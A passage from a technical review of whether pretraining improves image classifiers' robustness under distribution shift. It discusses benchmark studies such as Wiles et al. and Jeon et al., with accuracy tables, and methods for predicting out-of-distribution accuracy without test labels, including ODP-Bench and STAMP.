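The richer-features account predicts that pretraining will help when group frequencies change in CelebA's hair-colour task, but ordinary fine-tuning did not produce this gain. Training a new head corrected most of the worst-group errors, but it worked almost as well on a network trained from scratch, so pretraining contributed only a small part of the improvement. For this kind of shift, the density ratio better predicts the result of ordinary fine-tuning, while the balanced probe predicts what a developer could achieve by changing the head.

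Wildlife cameras are the hardest case to explain. Pretraining on objects worked as well as pretraining on animals, so counting animals would have been a misleading measure of coverage. The connectivity estimates were inconclusive. Because the shift is to new camera locations, any good starting point might be expected to help, but this does not explain why ImageNet labels helped and contrastive pretraining hardly did. None of the measurements would have predicted both results.

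The Quickdraw result is evidence against relying on the number of combinations alone, because the model failed even though its training data contained a linked set.

A gain on sketches is consistent with all the accounts, so it does little to distinguish them. A better test is to remove sketches from the pretraining data. Kempf and colleagues found that adding other styles, but no sketches, still improved CLIP's accuracy on sketches, so direct coverage explains only part of the improvement.

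### Different stages of training

Several of the accounts are compatible because they describe different stages of training. Coverage, richer features and connected domains concern what a model learns in pretraining, and the other two concern what happens to it during fine-tuning. A classifier can fail on sketches because it never learned suitable features in pretraining, because fine-tuning distorted them, or because the new head gives them the wrong weights. Evidence that one model failed for one of these reasons is not evidence against the other explanations in general.

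Accounts of the same stage can still conflict. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that combining a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one helps precisely when failures come from dataset bias. Feature-distortion theory predicts that the combination should also help on unfamiliar inputs, where fine-tuning hurts performance. The results for sketches favour the second prediction, because averaging the two models raised accuracy on a test set that is almost entirely out-of-support.

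### Comparisons across many shifts

The table includes only a few well-known cases, which might fit the accounts unusually well. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, provide a broader check. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, and created three kinds of shift by controlling attributes such as colour and shape:

- Under spurious correlation, an attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test.
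- Under low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training but common in the test.
- Under unseen data shift, some values appear only in the test.

If pretraining helps only where the fine-tuning data provide no information, it should help mainly with unseen values. Pretraining was among the best methods for unseen values, but it was also the most consistent method under low-data drift, and it improved accuracy under spurious correlation.

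This conflicts less with the account than it seems to. Wiles and colleagues compared accuracy, not effective robustness, so some of the gains they found may simply accompany higher ID accuracy. They also limited the number of examples from the rare groups, so those shifts are close to out-of-support ones.

Under spurious correlation, the best method was CycleGAN, an image-to-image network that can learn to change one attribute and keep the rest. Like the edited hair colours in CelebA, its images break the correlation directly, but the developer has to know which attribute to change.

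Under unseen data shift, the gains from pretraining did not follow obvious similarities between datasets. ImageNet pretraining worked best on four datasets of simple shapes and toys, but not on the tumour slides or the wildlife camera images, even though ImageNet contains many animals. The choice of label also mattered. On a dataset of coloured shapes, every method generalized perfectly to unseen shapes when the label was colour, but not to unseen colours when the label was shape. Simplicity bias could plausibly explain this, since colour is probably the easier feature.

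Wiles and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell from a dataset alone which method will work best. They also say it is unclear how to identify the shift that a given application faces. Every account in the table depends on identifying that shift.

Real tasks often combine several shifts. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, many with two or three shifts at once. Combined shifts were harder on average, but adding rare or unseen values to a spurious correlation hardly lowered accuracy further. The correlation was already the main problem, even though 1% of the training examples contradicted it.

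Pretraining on ImageNet improved the average accuracy of every method compared. The table gives the results, in per cent, for ordinary networks. The real tasks use wildlife camera photos, satellite images and tumour slides.

| Network | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pretrained | Real tasks, from scratch | Real tasks, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
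| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 47.0 | 67.5 |
| Vision transformer | 49.6 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 70.9 |

These are again plain accuracies, and because the real-task figures are averages over three tasks, pretraining may not have helped on every one. The benefit also depends on the network. On the real tasks, pretraining added about 8 points to the smallest network's accuracy and about 20 to that of each of the two networks in the last rows of the table.

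Jeon and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, including two versions of CLIP and OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Both CLIP versions scored 50.0% on the tumour slides, which is chance level for two classes. Models that had contrastive pretraining and were then fine-tuned did far better on the same task. The input coverage account would predict this gap if web images include few tissue slides, but the lack of fine-tuning could also explain much of it.

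### Predicting accuracy without test labels

Another approach tries to predict accuracy from a model's outputs on unlabelled test data, without explaining why some models are more robust. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored the methods by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the models exactly right and −1 if it reverses their order.

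The more successful methods include average thresholded confidence (ATC), neighbourhood invariance and agreement. ATC learns a confidence threshold and predicts that accuracy will equal the share of test images whose confidence exceeds it. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly altered. The agreement method uses how often different models give the same answer. The last column gives the number of the ten methods with a correlation above 0.7.

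| Test set | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 |

Earlier studies mostly used artificial corruptions, the easiest case. The failure on CelebA probably occurs because models that rely on gender can be very confident that a blond man is not blond, so their confidence does not reveal the error. To test this, Yu and colleagues divided PACS by object category, which creates subgroups without a strong shortcut. The average correlation for five methods was then between 0.64 and 0.79.

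Accuracy on the original ImageNet test set already ranks models well on ImageNet-V2, a close copy of that set. The methods can reproduce this ranking even if no model does better on ImageNet-V2 than its original accuracy would predict, so good predictions there do not mean that pretraining makes models robust to this shift.

The pretraining strategy affected how well the predictions worked. On PACS, Yu and colleagues compared networks pretrained with labels, with a contrastive method called MoCo, and with CLIP. For three of the four best prediction methods, including ATC and neighbourhood invariance, the rank correlation rose in that order. Agreement worked best after pretraining with labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that contrastive pretraining makes models less overconfident, which would help methods based on confidence. This explanation is tentative because the comparison covers one dataset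 and only ten networks per strategy for each held-out style. Still, a developer who changes the pretrained model may also need to reconsider how to predict its accuracy.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to rank models without any test images. Their score compares how far a model's outputs differ within related pairs of images and within random pairs:

score = 1 − (average squared difference within related pairs / average squared difference within random pairs)

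Related pairs show the same class or, for X-rays, the same patient. If the two averages are 0.3 and 1.2, the score is 0.75. Among 27 ImageNet models, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.984. On all five shifted test sets, the correlation was still at least 0.66 after adjusting for ImageNet accuracy.

The theory behind the score is much weaker than these correlations. Its approximate bound on OOD error includes the term 4 × (1 − score)/score, which alone is 97% at 0.805, the highest score among the fine-tuned X-ray models. The scores separated fully fine-tuned X-ray models from frozen pretrained networks with new heads, so part of the correlation on X-rays may reflect the difference between these two groups.

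The calculation uses no information about the test data, so a model has the same score whether the shift is to sketches or to new group frequencies. The score cannot predict which of those shifts pretraining will help with. Matching the score to the task can also matter. On an X-ray test set for pneumonia alone, the correlation was 0.31 with the general score and 0.66 with a version restricted to pneumonia.
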